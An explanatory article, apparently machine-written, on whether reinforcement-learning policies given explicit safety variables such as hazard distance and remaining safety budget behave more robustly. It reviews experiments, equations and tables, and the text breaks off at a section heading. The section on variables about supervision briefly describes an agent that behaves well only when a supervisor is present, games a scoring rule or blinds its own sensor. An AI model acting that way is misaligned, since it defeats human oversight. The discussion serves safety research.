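# Does giving a policy explicit access to safety-relevant variables make it more robust?

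## The question and the terms it needs

A designer can give an AI agent explicit access to safety-relevant variables, such as how close it is to a hazard or how much more harm it may cause before it must stop. Alternatively, the designer can leave the agent to infer these from camera images, text or other inputs. This choice arises for robots and for language model agents that read e-mails and web pages and act on them. The question is whether an agent given these variables behaves more safely when conditions change or when someone tampers with its inputs. Much of the disagreement depends on which variables the designer supplies, how they reach the agent and what "more safely" means.

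### A robot on an island

A small example can introduce most of the terms. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of simple test environments from the AI company DeepMind, describes a robot that has to cross an island to reach a goal. The island is a grid of cells surrounded by water. Stepping into the water breaks the robot and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). In MASA's *Island Navigation*, a software version of the same environment, the grid measures eight cells by six, and the goal is four moves from the start. Each ordinary step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 49 and entering the water earns −50, so the shortest safe route earns 46.

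Those numbers are the reward. At every step the agent receives an observation, which is whatever information the designer gives it about the current state of the world. Its policy turns that observation into an action, here a move in one of four directions. The policy is usually a neural network, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase the total reward.

Leike and colleagues also give the agent its Manhattan distance to the nearest water cell, which is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between the two. Any single move is harmless at distance three, but a wrong move at distance one ends the run. The distance is therefore a safety-relevant variable, meaning that its value changes which action is safe. An agent that receives the distance as an input has explicit access to it. Without that input, the agent has to infer how near the water is.

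The −50 for water puts danger into the reward, and that is a fragile way to express it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a penalty of 100 for a collision, which may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. Work on safe reinforcement learning therefore often keeps a second tally, the cost, which in MASA's version is 1 for entering the water and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process puts the two tallies together. As Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, define it, the task is to find the policy π that solves

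maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ β

where J(π) is the expected total reward over an episode, J_C(π) the expected total cost, and β the safety budget. (Both totals usually give later steps somewhat less weight.) The constraint holds on average, so a policy that satisfies it may still overspend in a particular episode. Budgets vary a good deal. Mani and colleagues use a budget of 10 in two simulated navigation tasks, whereas *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for zero wherever the real requirement is that the unsafe event never happens.

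### Two things "infer" can mean

Suppose the designer withholds the distance. How hard the agent's position then becomes depends on what is left in the observation.

Mani and colleagues gave the policy a picture of the whole island grid as input. The picture shows every water cell. The distance to water is the smallest sum of row and column differences between the agent and any water cell, so it can be computed from the picture. The policy has all the information it needs, but it has to learn this calculation, or an equivalent one, from rewards and failures.

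It may seem odd that supplying a computable variable could help at all. Information theory has a result, the data processing inequality, by which no function of an input can carry more information about a target than the input itself. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, answer that the standard measure assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. They define information relative to a family V of predictors that the learner can actually use:

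I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Here H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected prediction error (in log loss) that any predictor in V achieves on Y given X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the same without X. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula reduces to the standard measure. If V is smaller, processing the input can raise the usable information. The paper's example is an encrypted message, which carries the same amount of standard information as the plain text but gives almost no usable information to someone who cannot break the code. The water distance is a much milder case, since a small network with little experience may predict danger more easily from one number than from a picture of 48 cells.

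In MASA's version of the island, by contrast, the agent observes only the robot's column, its row and the distance, with no picture of the map. This gives 8 × 6 × 13 = 624 possible inputs. Without the distance, only the coordinates remain. They are still enough on a single fixed island, because the water never moves and a policy can learn the coast cell by cell. If the coastline varies from episode to episode, as it does in the four layouts that Mani and colleagues drew to stop their agents memorising a route, the same coordinates may be inland on one island and on the shore of another. The distance is then a hidden variable, because it cannot be calculated from the coordinates.

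Researchers call this condition partial observability. An agent in it can at best keep a belief, which Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, write as

b_t(s) = Pr(s_t = s | h_t, b_0)

This is the probability that the world is in state s at time t, given the history h_t of past observations and actions and the agent's initial belief b_0. The agent must remember or guess what it cannot observe. On the island, memory is a poor substitute for observing the water, because an agent that sees only its coordinates gets direct evidence of water only by falling in.

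Whether a variable is computable or hidden affects how to interpret an experiment. If the policy could compute the variable from its other inputs, any benefit of supplying it comes from making learning easier, and more data or a larger network might in principle produce the same behaviour without it. Supplying a hidden variable gives the policy information that no amount of training could provide.

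Under new conditions, a variable can be in the observation and still be effectively hidden from the policy. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robotic zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It has a hand-drawn map that unambiguously identifies the right enclosure. It could also peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. Reading the map is better in the training zoos, because the robot can learn those maps perfectly. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and peeking is better if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly. The otters' location is in the observation but effectively hidden from this robot, which Ghosh and colleagues call implicit partial observability. Similarly, a policy that computes the water distance perfectly on four islands may be guessing it on a fifth.

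### Three ways of supplying a variable

The simplest way to give a policy explicit access to a variable is to add it to the usual observation. *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* (Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun, 2019) gave driving and game-playing agents depth maps and object labels alongside the camera image. In some runs the simulator supplied the true values. In others a separate network predicted them from the same image, so the extra input contained no new information and could be wrong. In both cases the policy keeps its original input and can ignore the addition.

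A designer who wants to force the policy to use these variables can instead replace the observation with them. The policy then receives only a short list of variables with human-readable names, so it must base every action on them and cannot use anything the list leaves out. This design is called a bottleneck, and its best-known form is the concept bottleneck model. MASA's agent comes close to one, since it acts on two coordinates and a distance and never receives the map.

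The variable can also be available only during training, in which case engineers call it privileged information. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a simulator exposes contact forces, exact velocities and the shape of the terrain, which a physical robot may not be able to measure. In an asymmetric actor–critic design, the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, receives these values. The actor, which is the policy itself, learns from ordinary observations. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, show that the critic can work with a few chosen signals instead of the full state. Huang and colleagues apply the idea to safe reinforcement learning and switch off every privileged component at deployment. Another design trains a teacher policy on the privileged values, then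 trains a student to imitate it from the observations the robot will have at deployment.

Privileged training differs from explicit access because the deployed policy does not have the variable and still has to infer it. A good result therefore shows that the variable helped training, but not whether the policy would do better if it had the variable when deployed. Imitation can also fail in ways that affect safety. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, trained language model agents to match the outputs of the same model when it had task-specific instructions in its context. Without the instructions, one trained agent kept the teacher's quick two-step approach, but called the wrong software function, declared the task complete before computing anything and submitted a variable that did not exist. A student robot would have the same problem if it copied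 a teacher's confident walk along the shore without knowing where the shore is.

### What the variables describe

Distance to water belongs to the largest group of variables, which describe hazards in the world. Mani and colleagues use a similar variable that is learned, a prediction of how many steps the agent is from an unsafe state.

The remaining safety budget is a different sort of quantity because it depends on what the agent has already done. It equals the budget β minus the cost so far. Two moments can look identical to a camera but call for different actions if the agent has used none of its budget in one and nearly all of it in the other. Sauté RL, one of the methods Mani and colleagues test, includes the remaining budget in the state.

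Variables about the source of an input matter most to agents that read text. An instruction to transfer money may come from the agent's user or from a stranger who planted it in an e-mail, and the words can be the same in both cases. Whether the agent can safely obey depends on who wrote the instruction. One such variable is a label that marks each passage as coming from the user or from outside.

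Finally, some variables describe the agent's own scoring and supervision, such as how someone will grade its work or whether anyone is watching. Leike and colleagues built a gridworld for this case too. A coin toss decides at the start of each episode whether a supervisor is present, and the agent receives the result. If it takes a shortcut across a yellow tile, it loses 30 points when the supervisor is there and nothing otherwise. The designers want the agent to take the long way round regardless. Such variables fit the definition of safety relevance awkwardly, since the supervisor's presence changes which action scores higher but not which action is right. A well-behaved agent would therefore ignore this variable, whereas it would respond to the water distance.

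### What counts as safer

Studies in this field report at least three outcomes, often under the one word "safety".

One measure is the number of violations during training. The island environment was designed for this, and Leike and colleagues require the agent to keep its distance from the water above zero even while it is still learning. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) also counts violations throughout learning. *SB-TRPO* assumes that training takes place in a simulator, where accidents hurt nobody, so it measures only the finished policy's violations. Both choices are valid, but a method can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

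Safe behaviour in new conditions is a separate matter. Ghosh and colleagues split the state into a context, which stays fixed for an episode, and a part that changes from step to step. An agent trains in some contexts and later meets others, such as a different coastline or a slippery floor. This difference between training and later use is called a distribution shift. Leike and colleagues test how agents handle such a shift with a lava lake whose bridge moves by one cell after training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent can fail such a test either by losing its competence or by competently pursuing the wrong goal.

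Tampering makes the input false. For example, an attacker might alter the signal so that the distance reads three while the robot stands on the shore. An agent can also corrupt its own input, as in another of DeepMind's gridworlds, where putting a bucket over its head makes every tomato plant look watered. A policy that relies on an accurate number may cope well with a new coastline, but the same reliance may make it do badly when the number is wrong.

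For this question, robustness means safe and competent behaviour in new conditions or under tampering. Fewer accidents during training are desirable but do not establish robustness in this sense. Leike and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any problem where the reward already expresses everything the designer wants, so they count safe exploration as a robustness problem. The measure has to include competence because a robot that never leaves its starting cell would stay out of the water but fail at its task.

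### Four positions

Supporters of direct access want to give the policy information about hazards and its remaining budget as inputs, because they think an agent that has to discover danger through penalties will learn about it late or incorrectly. They expect these variables to keep their meaning when the environment changes, so that behaviour based on them carries over.

Supporters of the bottleneck think adding variables is not enough, because the policy can still rely on anything else that correlated with reward in training. They would make every decision pass through named concepts, which a person can inspect and correct.

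A first group of critics replies that training favours whatever feature predicts reward most easily, and that a safety variable given directly to the policy is an obvious candidate. If that variable correlates with danger only under training conditions, the policy will still follow it when conditions change and the correlation no longer holds.

Other critics worry about giving an agent variables that describe its scoring and supervision. An agent that can tell when someone is checking can behave well only at those times, and one that knows the scoring rule can satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose. These critics would rather withhold such variables, or at least make sure that the agent gains nothing by knowing them.

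## The case for showing a policy its hazards and its remaining safety budget

The case for direct access begins with a result from decision theory: free information cannot leave an ideal decision-maker worse off on average. The statistician I. J. Good gave a short proof in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Suppose an agent must choose an action a, its reward u(a, S) depends on a state S that it does not know, and it can first look at a variable X. Then

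max_a E[u(a, S)] ≤ E[ max_a E[u(a, S) | X] ]

The left side is the best average reward available without X. The right side is the average reward of an agent that picks the best action for each value of X. The inequality holds because the second agent can always ignore X and act as the first would. The second agent does strictly better if X sometimes takes a value for which the first agent's action is not the best. A safety-relevant variable is likely to have such values, since by definition it changes which action is safe.

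David Blackwell, another statistician, had proved a more general theorem about comparing sources of information in the early 1950s. One source is at least as useful as another in every decision problem exactly when someone could reproduce the second from the first by discarding detail or adding noise. A policy that receives its usual observation plus the distance to water can reproduce the usual observation by dropping the distance. Adding the distance therefore cannot lower the best possible performance in any task. The same holds under a safety budget, because every policy that met the budget without using the distance is still available.

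### What the argument guarantees

The guarantee concerns average reward, which can rise without any reduction in accidents. On the island, the shortest safe route takes four moves and earns 46. Suppose that on half of the islands the first cell of this route is water, where the run ends at −50, and that a dry detour of six moves always earns 44. An agent that cannot tell the islands apart does best to take the detour every time. An agent that knows which island it is on can take the short route when it is dry and the detour otherwise, for an average of 45. It earns one point more on average, but neither agent has any accidents.

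Now suppose that only one island in a hundred has water on the short route. The short route then has the better average, about 45.04, so the uninformed agent takes it and ends up in the water on one island in a hundred. Giving the agent the same information prevents all of these accidents.

Information can also increase accidents. With these rewards, the short route is the better choice whenever the chance of water is below 1 in 48. Suppose a "dry" reading from an imperfect sensor lowers that chance from one half to one in a hundred. An agent that used to take the detour will now take the short route after each dry reading and enter the water one time in a hundred. Its average reward goes up, as Good's argument implies, but so does its accident rate. Better information improves the trade-off between reward and safety, but the reward and the safety budget determine how the agent uses that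 improvement.

The argument also assumes an agent that few trained policies resemble. Good's agent has the right probabilities and finds the best action for each value of X. If a sensor fails more often than the agent expects, or if conditions have changed since training, the extra variable can lower its actual reward. The argument also assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour because the agent has the information, and that the information is free, whereas a neural network may need more training to use an extra input. Good and Blackwell therefore show that a good use of the variable exists, but only experiments can show whether training finds it.

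### A variable that the observation leaves out

The remaining safety budget is a clear example of a variable that the ordinary observation does not determine. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add it to the state as a number z that starts at the budget d and changes after every step:

z(0) = d

z(t+1) = (z(t) − cost(t)) / γ

Here γ is the discount factor for cost. With a budget of 3 and γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 on the first step leaves 2. Dividing by γ gives about 2.22, because a cost on the next step counts only 0.9 times as much. Without discounting, γ is 1 and z is the amount left.

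Costs are never negative, so once the remaining safety budget z falls below zero, the agent cannot undo the violation. From then on, Sauté RL replaces the task reward with a fixed penalty at every step. Sootla and colleagues prove, under mild continuity conditions, that the best policy for this modified problem needs only the ordinary state and z. As the penalty grows, the problem approaches one in which the total cost must stay within the budget with probability one, a stricter requirement than in the usual constrained Markov decision process, which limits only the average cost.

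*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), the same group's second paper, uses a simple example to show why knowing the agent's position is not enough. A robot must pass through a hazardous region to reach its goal, and every moment there uses up some of its safety budget. Two paths lead through the region and cross in the middle. Each path stays within the budget, but a robot that switches paths at the crossing may exceed it.

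Suppose the budget is 3 units and there is no discounting. Path A uses 2 units before the crossing and 1 after it, while Path B uses 1 before and 2 after.

| Before the crossing | After the crossing | Total cost | z at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2) | A (1) | 3 | 1 |
| A (2) | B (2) | 4 | 1 |
| B (1) | A (1) | 2 | 2 |
| B (1) | B (2) | 3 | 2 |

A policy that receives only the robot's position gets the same input at the crossing whichever way the robot came, so it can guarantee safety only by always finishing on A. A robot that arrived on B then leaves one unit of budget unused and, if finishing on B is quicker, takes longer than necessary. A policy that also receives the remaining budget z can finish on B when z is 2 and on A when z is 1.

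The usual constraint limits only the average cost, so the position-only policy can also satisfy it by choosing the ending at random. Suppose the robot arrives equally often by each path and the policy chooses the ending with a coin toss. The four totals are equally likely and average exactly 3, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though it exceeds the budget in a quarter of its episodes. A policy given z can take B's ending just as often without ever exceeding the budget.

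The example reflects a general result in Eitan Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). If the constraint applies only to the average, and reward and cost have the same discount factor, some policy that uses only the ordinary state (and the time, where episodes have a fixed length) does as well as any policy with memory. The policy then doesn't need to see its remaining budget, though seeing it may still make a good policy easier to find. The remaining budget is essential information when the limit applies to each episode.

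### Experiments with the budget state

Sootla and colleagues removed z from Sauté RL to test what it contributed. They used two balancing tasks, with five training runs for each variant and 100 test episodes for each trained policy. In the double pendulum task, the version without z balanced much worse but incurred much lower safety costs. They attribute this to hedging, because the policy could not observe how much of its budget was left. This matches the behavior of the robot that always finishes on A.

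In the other task, a single pendulum swinging up from rest, removing z did little harm. Every episode started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at any given moment varied little between episodes, and the policy didn't need it as an input.

Sauté RL also kept a simulated robot within its limit in almost every episode of a navigation task. With a budget of 20, it used 0.19 on average and 0 at the 99th percentile. The Lagrangian version of the TRPO algorithm, a standard method that limits only the average, used 19.21 on average and about 55 at the 99th percentile. The Lagrangian agent therefore met its constraint, because its average was below 20. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of z, because Sauté RL also changes the reward and enforces a different constraint.

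The second paper, which introduces a method called Simmer, also tests the budget state z under average constraints. Its baselines are Lagrangian methods, which subtract a weighted cost from the reward, raising the weight when the agent exceeds its cost limit and lowering it when the agent stays below. On the single pendulum, a Lagrangian version of PPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm) had trouble converging. With z added and the settings unchanged, its average cost almost never exceeded the limit. In a navigation task with a large hazard in front of the goal, adding z to a stronger baseline, PID Lagrangian, also made training steadier and the resulting behaviour safer.

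Both comparisons rest on three training runs per variant, and Sootla and colleagues report them only as curves. They also acknowledge that tuning could improve plain PPO. They argue that z helps by making the feedback easier to learn from, which fits the point about average constraints. Without z, an algorithm learns that an episode went over budget only when the episode ends, while z gives the distance to a violation at every step.

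Simmer's larger tests are weaker evidence for the remaining-budget variable than they may appear. On six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments, the full method had a markedly lower cost during training than PID Lagrangian. On the task PointGoal1, it incurred 1.77 units of cost per hundred steps, compared with 2.51 for PID Lagrangian. Its final return (the total reward of an episode) was slightly lower, at 25.24 compared with 26.23. But the two methods had different budgets, which can explain almost all of the gap in cost on this task. The full method raises its budget from 10 to 25 in steps of five during training, while PID Lagrangian has a budget of 25 throughout. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an agent that used exactly its budget at each stage would average 1.75 per hundred steps under the rising budget and 2.5 under the fixed one.

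Including the remaining budget in the state could let an operator tighten a trained policy's limit without retraining it. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60, then tested them with budgets of 40 and 80 by changing the starting value of z. The policies did about as well as ones trained for those budgets, apart from a few episodes that went over the limit. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the new limits more reliably. The tests changed only the budget and used the same pendulum throughout.

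### What the 2026 work on budgets adds

Subtracting costs from a budget works well when actions have predictable results. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, point out that it does not suffice when chance plays a part. Their method uses the budget to decide which actions the agent may take. For each state s and action a, it estimates Q_C*(s, a), the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve after taking a. With a remaining budget δ, the agent may choose only from the set

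A_P(s, δ) = { a : Q_C*(s, a) ≤ δ }

If the results of actions are certain, an agent that starts with a permitted action will always have another one available, but this can fail when results depend on chance. Suppose the budget is 3 and an action is free but leads, with equal probability, to a state where no further cost arises or to one where a cost of 6 is unavoidable. The expected cost is 3, so the action is permitted. If the agent is unlucky, it has 3 left and faces a cost of 6, and no permitted action remains. The exact remaining budget is the obvious choice to show a policy, but it may not keep the policy safe in such environments. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity there, with its own rule for starting and updating it.

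Their agents learn only from recorded data, which suits settings where trial and error isn't possible or acceptable. One test uses past ship movements in the Singapore Strait. They report that the method matches or outperforms earlier ones while staying safe, but it also removes actions from the agent's choice rather than only informing the policy.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) provides the strongest theoretical support for a budget-like variable. It studies an agent that never restarts and must keep its long-run average cost within a limit. The added variable is the accumulated violation, which rises when the agent's cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The reward includes a penalty for raising this variable, and the penalty is larger when the variable is already high.

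The algorithm's regret is the reward it loses while learning compared with the best policy. Its regret and its accumulated violation both grow in proportion to √T over T steps, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on this rate for both at once. Earlier computationally efficient algorithms had managed only T^(2/3) in this setting. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, this is the difference between 1,000 and 10,000.

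The proof also helps explain why the variable is useful. A Lagrangian method keeps adjusting its weight on cost, so the reward changes while the agent is learning. When the accumulated violation is part of the state, the reward for each state and action stays fixed. The agent also doesn't have to learn how the new variable changes, because simple arithmetic determines it. The extra input therefore adds almost nothing to what the agent must learn, as the decision-theoretic argument requires.

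Yu and colleagues also ran a small test of 32,000 steps ten times. Their algorithm had less regret and fewer violations than the most comparable earlier one, but they did not run theirs without the added variable. The guarantee covers learning within one fixed environment with few states, not new conditions.

### A variable the policy could work out for itself

In the island experiment by Mani and colleagues, the policy could use its picture of the grid to compute its distance to the water. The researchers trained DQN, a standard algorithm, with and without the true distance as an extra input. DQN learns a Q-value for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward that will follow.

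Without access to its distance from the water, the agent had low Q-values almost everywhere. It learned to move back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ended after 100 steps. This kept it out of the water, but it rarely reached the goal. With access to the distance, it assigned low values to cells next to the water and high values to cells three steps away. It explored much more of the island and ended with an optimal policy.

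Mani and colleagues attribute the failure to primacy bias, the tendency of early experience to dominate what a network learns later. An untrained agent falls into the water often, and the heavy penalties make every cell look bad. The agent stops exploring and never collects the experience that would correct this view. Periodically resetting the network is a known remedy, but in their test it led to many more falls and barely improved performance.

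In this experiment, the extra information mainly helped the agent perform better at its task. Both agents eventually learned to stay out of the water, but only the informed agent could do so and still complete the task.

### Learning the variable from experience

A designer can rarely supply the true distance to every hazard, so Mani and colleagues train a second network, the steps-to-cost model, to predict how many steps the agent is from an unsafe event. Its training labels come from the agent's own history. If a robot makes five moves and the fifth takes it into the water, the five states in which it chose those moves receive the labels 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If an episode ends without an unsafe event, every state in it receives the maximum label H, called the safety horizon.

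For each state s, the network outputs a probability p_t(s) for each number of steps t from 1 to H. Training minimises the loss

L(s) = − Σ_t 1[label(s) = t] · log p_t(s)

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Only one term survives for each example, so the loss is small when the network gave a high probability to what actually happened. The policy then receives the original state together with the whole set of probabilities. If the observation is an image, the probabilities join the features that another part of the network extracts from it.

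In practice, the researchers group the steps into bins of four, so a horizon of 80 steps adds 20 numbers to the policy's input. The model learns alongside the policy and needs no outside data, but it needs some failures to learn from.

The labels reflect how the agent tends to behave as well as where the hazards are, so the prediction differs from a distance on a map. A cell three steps from the water can have a label of nine if the agent wandered before falling in. Mani and colleagues train the model on experience from many recent versions of the policy, so that its predictions depend more on the state than on any one policy's behavior. But they discard the oldest experience because it comes from policies too unlike the current one.

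They added the model to four existing methods for safe reinforcement learning and trained each version five times on four tasks. In PointGoal1, a simulated robot has to reach a target and avoid hazardous areas. In AdroitHandPen, a robot hand has to turn a pen without dropping it. The figure after ± is the spread across the five runs.

| Method | PointGoal1 return, without → with | PointGoal1 cost per 100 steps, without → with | AdroitHandPen failures, without → with |
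|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6.25 ± 3.28 → 11.63 ± 2.28 | 1.61 ± 0.12 → 1.49 ± 0.03 | 6,667 ± 363 → 4,797 ± 931 |
| TRPO-PID | 2.96 ± 2.61 → 7.31 ± 2.85 | 1.09 ± 0.02 → 1.07 ± 0.02 | 6,629 ± 445 → 5,311 ± 741 |
| CRPO | 7.49 ± 1.56 → 10.49 ± 4.64 | 1.58 ± 0.13 → 1.51 ± 0.02 | 5,752 ± 1,146 → 4,626 ± 447 |
| Sauté RL | 3.63 ± 1.73 → 4.46 ± 1.25 | 1.08 ± 0.02 → 1.05 ± 0.01 | 9,100 ± 2,557 → 6,316 ± 1,634 |

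Every average in the table improved, as did every average for the other two tasks, which involve driving and pressing buttons. This consistency is more persuasive than any single comparison, because with five runs many of the spreads overlap.

The size of the effect varies a good deal. With the model, CPO, a method designed to satisfy the constraint at every update, nearly doubled its return on PointGoal1, but its cost rate fell by only about 7%. The budget for this task allows one unit of cost per hundred steps, and CPO exceeded that during training with and without the model. The safety gain was larger with the robot hand, where CPO dropped the pen 28% less often.

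### When the variable helps and when it does not

If the benefit comes from sparing the policy a difficult calculation, it should be greater when the calculation is harder. Mani and colleagues tested this on PointGoal1 by giving CPO different sensors. LiDAR, which measures distances to nearby objects, gives the policy fairly direct information about hazards, while depth and colour images require more processing.

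| Sensor | Return, without → with | Cost per 100 steps, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 6.45 ± 2.91 → 11.63 ± 2.28 | 1.61 ± 0.12 → 1.49 ± 0.03 |
| Depth image | 3.78 ± 2.41 → 9.44 ± 3.86 | 1.91 ± 0.48 → 1.66 ± 0.10 |
| Colour image | 2.54 ± 1.84 → 8.13 ± 4.46 | 2.00 ± 0.33 → 1.70 ± 0.37 |

The average cost fell by about 7% with LiDAR, 13% with depth images and 15% with colour images. The paper reports larger percentages, which are correct only for the part of the cost above 1.0. The return rose by five to six points with every sensor. This is a much larger proportion of CPO's low score from colour images alone, but not a larger absolute gain. The results tend to support the prediction, but those for depth and colour images vary too much to settle it.

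Another test shows that supplying a safety variable doesn't help if the learning system already has the same information. Mani and colleagues replaced the distribution over steps with a single number, the expected likelihood that the current policy would enter an unsafe state. CPO's performance did not improve. They explain that CPO already trains a cost critic, a network that estimates the current policy's future cost and guides each update. The estimate was therefore already shaping the policy's training, even though the policy had not received it as an input. A distribution over steps learned from the current policy alone did help, though less than one learned from a mixture of recent policies.

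This result weakens a simple version of the case for direct access. If the policy had mainly needed a danger reading when it acted, the single number should have helped. One number may also be too coarse, since it cannot distinguish a near hazard from a distant one. Either way, adding a safety variable to a system with a good cost critic may not help unless the variable provides information missing from the critic.

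Showing a policy its remaining budget can fail for a different reason. Sauté RL had the lowest cost rates on PointGoal1, where an agent can incur several small costs before it reaches its limit. But it had the most failures of the four methods with the robot hand, and its total cost during training in the driving task was 10,170, compared with 2,715 for CPO. The researchers suspect that the budget variable provides no useful information in these tasks until it is too late. The hand can drop the pen only once per episode, for example, so the budget stays at its starting value until the drop.

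The remaining budget describes how much harm the agent is still allowed to cause, and the steps-to-cost model describes how close the next harm is. Sauté RL improved on all four tasks when it received both. In the driving task, its total cost fell to 8,682, still more than three times that of plain CPO.

The steps-to-cost model also has weaknesses. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in a hazard. An agent at the start of the track can no longer avoid the hazard, but the model rates its state as safe because the hazard is many steps away. The model also treats all unsafe events alike, whether the robot brushes against an obstacle or destroys itself.

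### Safety in training and safety afterwards

Most of this evidence concerns the agent's behavior during training. The tables by Mani and colleagues give failures as totals and cost rates as averages over all of training, so they do not show how safe the finished policy is. In their work on Sauté RL, Sootla and colleagues instead test finished policies, and they state that their method does not address violations during training.

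Mani and colleagues ran one transfer test. They trained the steps-to-cost model on PointButton1, where the robot has to press buttons in the right order while avoiding hazards and moving objects, and then used it on PointGoal1. With the model frozen, CPO learned the new task faster and met its cost limit sooner than it did without the model. The frozen model also helped when the new task had a different cost limit, which makes sense because the number of steps to a hazard does not depend on that limit.

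This is limited evidence of robustness. The tasks share a robot and a simulator, and the researchers merged the LiDAR readings so that both tasks had the same input format. More importantly, the policy kept training in the new task. The experiment therefore shows that an old danger signal can speed up new learning, but not how a fully trained policy would behave if its surroundings changed. Testing that requires running the policy in changed environments without further training.

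A learned safety variable can also become somewhat inaccurate when it is moved between closely related tasks. On PointGoal1, a steps-to-cost model trained from scratch led to better final performance than one trained on PointButton1 and then frozen. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the two tasks distribute their hazards. Training the old model further on PointGoal1 closed the gap.

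### Information compared with enforcement

A designer who knows which states are dangerous can give the policy that information, and can also use it to build a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions before the agent takes them. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) compared these two uses in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, on six grid-world tasks where the agent cannot observe its full situation.

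Both uses start from a partial model of the environment, which lists the possible transitions but not how likely they are. A state estimator uses this model and the history of observations to work out the set of states the agent might be in. The agent receives this set as an extra input, and the shield uses it to check each action. The shield permits an action only if, whatever happens next, the agent can still avoid every bad state and eventually reach its goal.

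The state estimator helped. In a task called Obstacle, the agent moves through a maze of traps without knowing its exact position or how far each move will take it. An agent with the estimator quickly learned which situations were promising, while even a shielded agent needed about 2,000 episodes without it. Across the tasks, however, the shield improved learning more than the estimator did, and only the shield prevented violations. Carr and colleagues counted an agent's violations over 5,000 episodes, at most one per episode, and averaged the counts across the six tasks.

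| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

These counts do not separate agents with the estimator from those without it, but Carr and colleagues report that unshielded agents made unsafe choices even when they had the estimator.

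An example from Obstacle suggests why. At one point the agent could be in either of two columns. Moving south was a good choice in one, but in the other it could lead to a trap and a penalty of 1,000. The agent had the full set of its possible positions, rated south as the best action and ended up in the trap. Like the island agent with the imperfect sensor, it took a gamble that its reward estimates favoured. More information about its current position would have helped, but it gambled because of its objective.

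In the most direct comparison, run in the Obstacle maze, an unshielded agent received the observation, the set of possible states and a list of the actions that the shield would have allowed. It still did worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation. Although the list identified every safe action, the unshielded agent had to learn by trial and error to follow it, whereas the shielded agent did not. The shielded agent also gained more useful experience, because an agent acting at random in this maze crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but survived for about 47 and reached the goal with one.

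The shield's guarantee holds only if its model includes every transition that can occur, and many environments have no such model. The shield can also be too restrictive. In a task where a rover must reach its destination without running out of fuel, the shield forces it to turn back and recharge whenever there is any chance of being stranded. If an episode is too short for these detours, the shielded rover never arrives, while an unshielded one often succeeds by taking the risk.

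## The case for making a policy act through named concepts only

In the island example, supporters of the bottleneck would take away the picture and give the policy only the distance to water and a few other named variables. By Blackwell's theorem, removing information cannot help an ideal decision-maker, so their case depends on how real training works. A network trained on one island can memorise the picture. Without the picture, it has to find another way to earn the reward, which may be more likely to work elsewhere.

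### A smaller view of a gridworld

Altmann, Ritz and colleagues (2023), in *CROP*, tested this idea in a world much like the island. A grid of seven by nine cells contains walls, holes and a goal. Reaching the goal earns 50, each step costs 1, and falling into a hole costs 50 and ends the episode. The researchers trained every agent on a single layout, then tested it without further training on a layout with the holes in different places. Some agents received the whole grid. Others received one of three reduced views:

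- a window of five by five cells centred on the agent
- the four cells next to the agent
- the horizontal and vertical distances to the nearest wall, free cell, hole and goal

The agents that saw the whole grid mastered the training layout but scored about −50 on the new one, roughly the penalty for falling into a hole. Agents given any of the reduced views scored above 38, close to the best possible result. These figures are averages over eight training runs. A map of the preferred move in each cell showed that the whole-grid policy led straight to the nearest hole. The policy with the five-by-five window took a shortest path to the goal from every cell, although the agent had always started in the same corner during training.

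The effect is large but has two possible causes. The reduced views leave things out, and they describe what remains relative to the agent. A hole directly to the right is equally dangerous on every layout, whereas a hole in row 3, column 5 is a danger only if the agent is next to it. Supporters of direct access would expect an agent given both the whole grid and the agent-centred view to do well. Altmann and colleagues did not train such an agent, so their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. One of their reduced views also contains the distance to the nearest hole, which is similar to the variable that helped Mani and colleagues' island agent.

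Their maze experiments, which have no holes, gave more mixed results. In one test, agents trained on 100 small random mazes and then faced a new one. Agents with reduced views scored about 40. An agent with the whole grid did well at first, but as training continued, its score in the new maze fell almost to −100, the score for never reaching the goal. In larger random mazes, only agents with the five-by-five window learned good policies. Agents with the whole grid or either of the two sparser views failed even in the mazes they trained on, so a view can omit too much as well as too little.

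### How a concept bottleneck works

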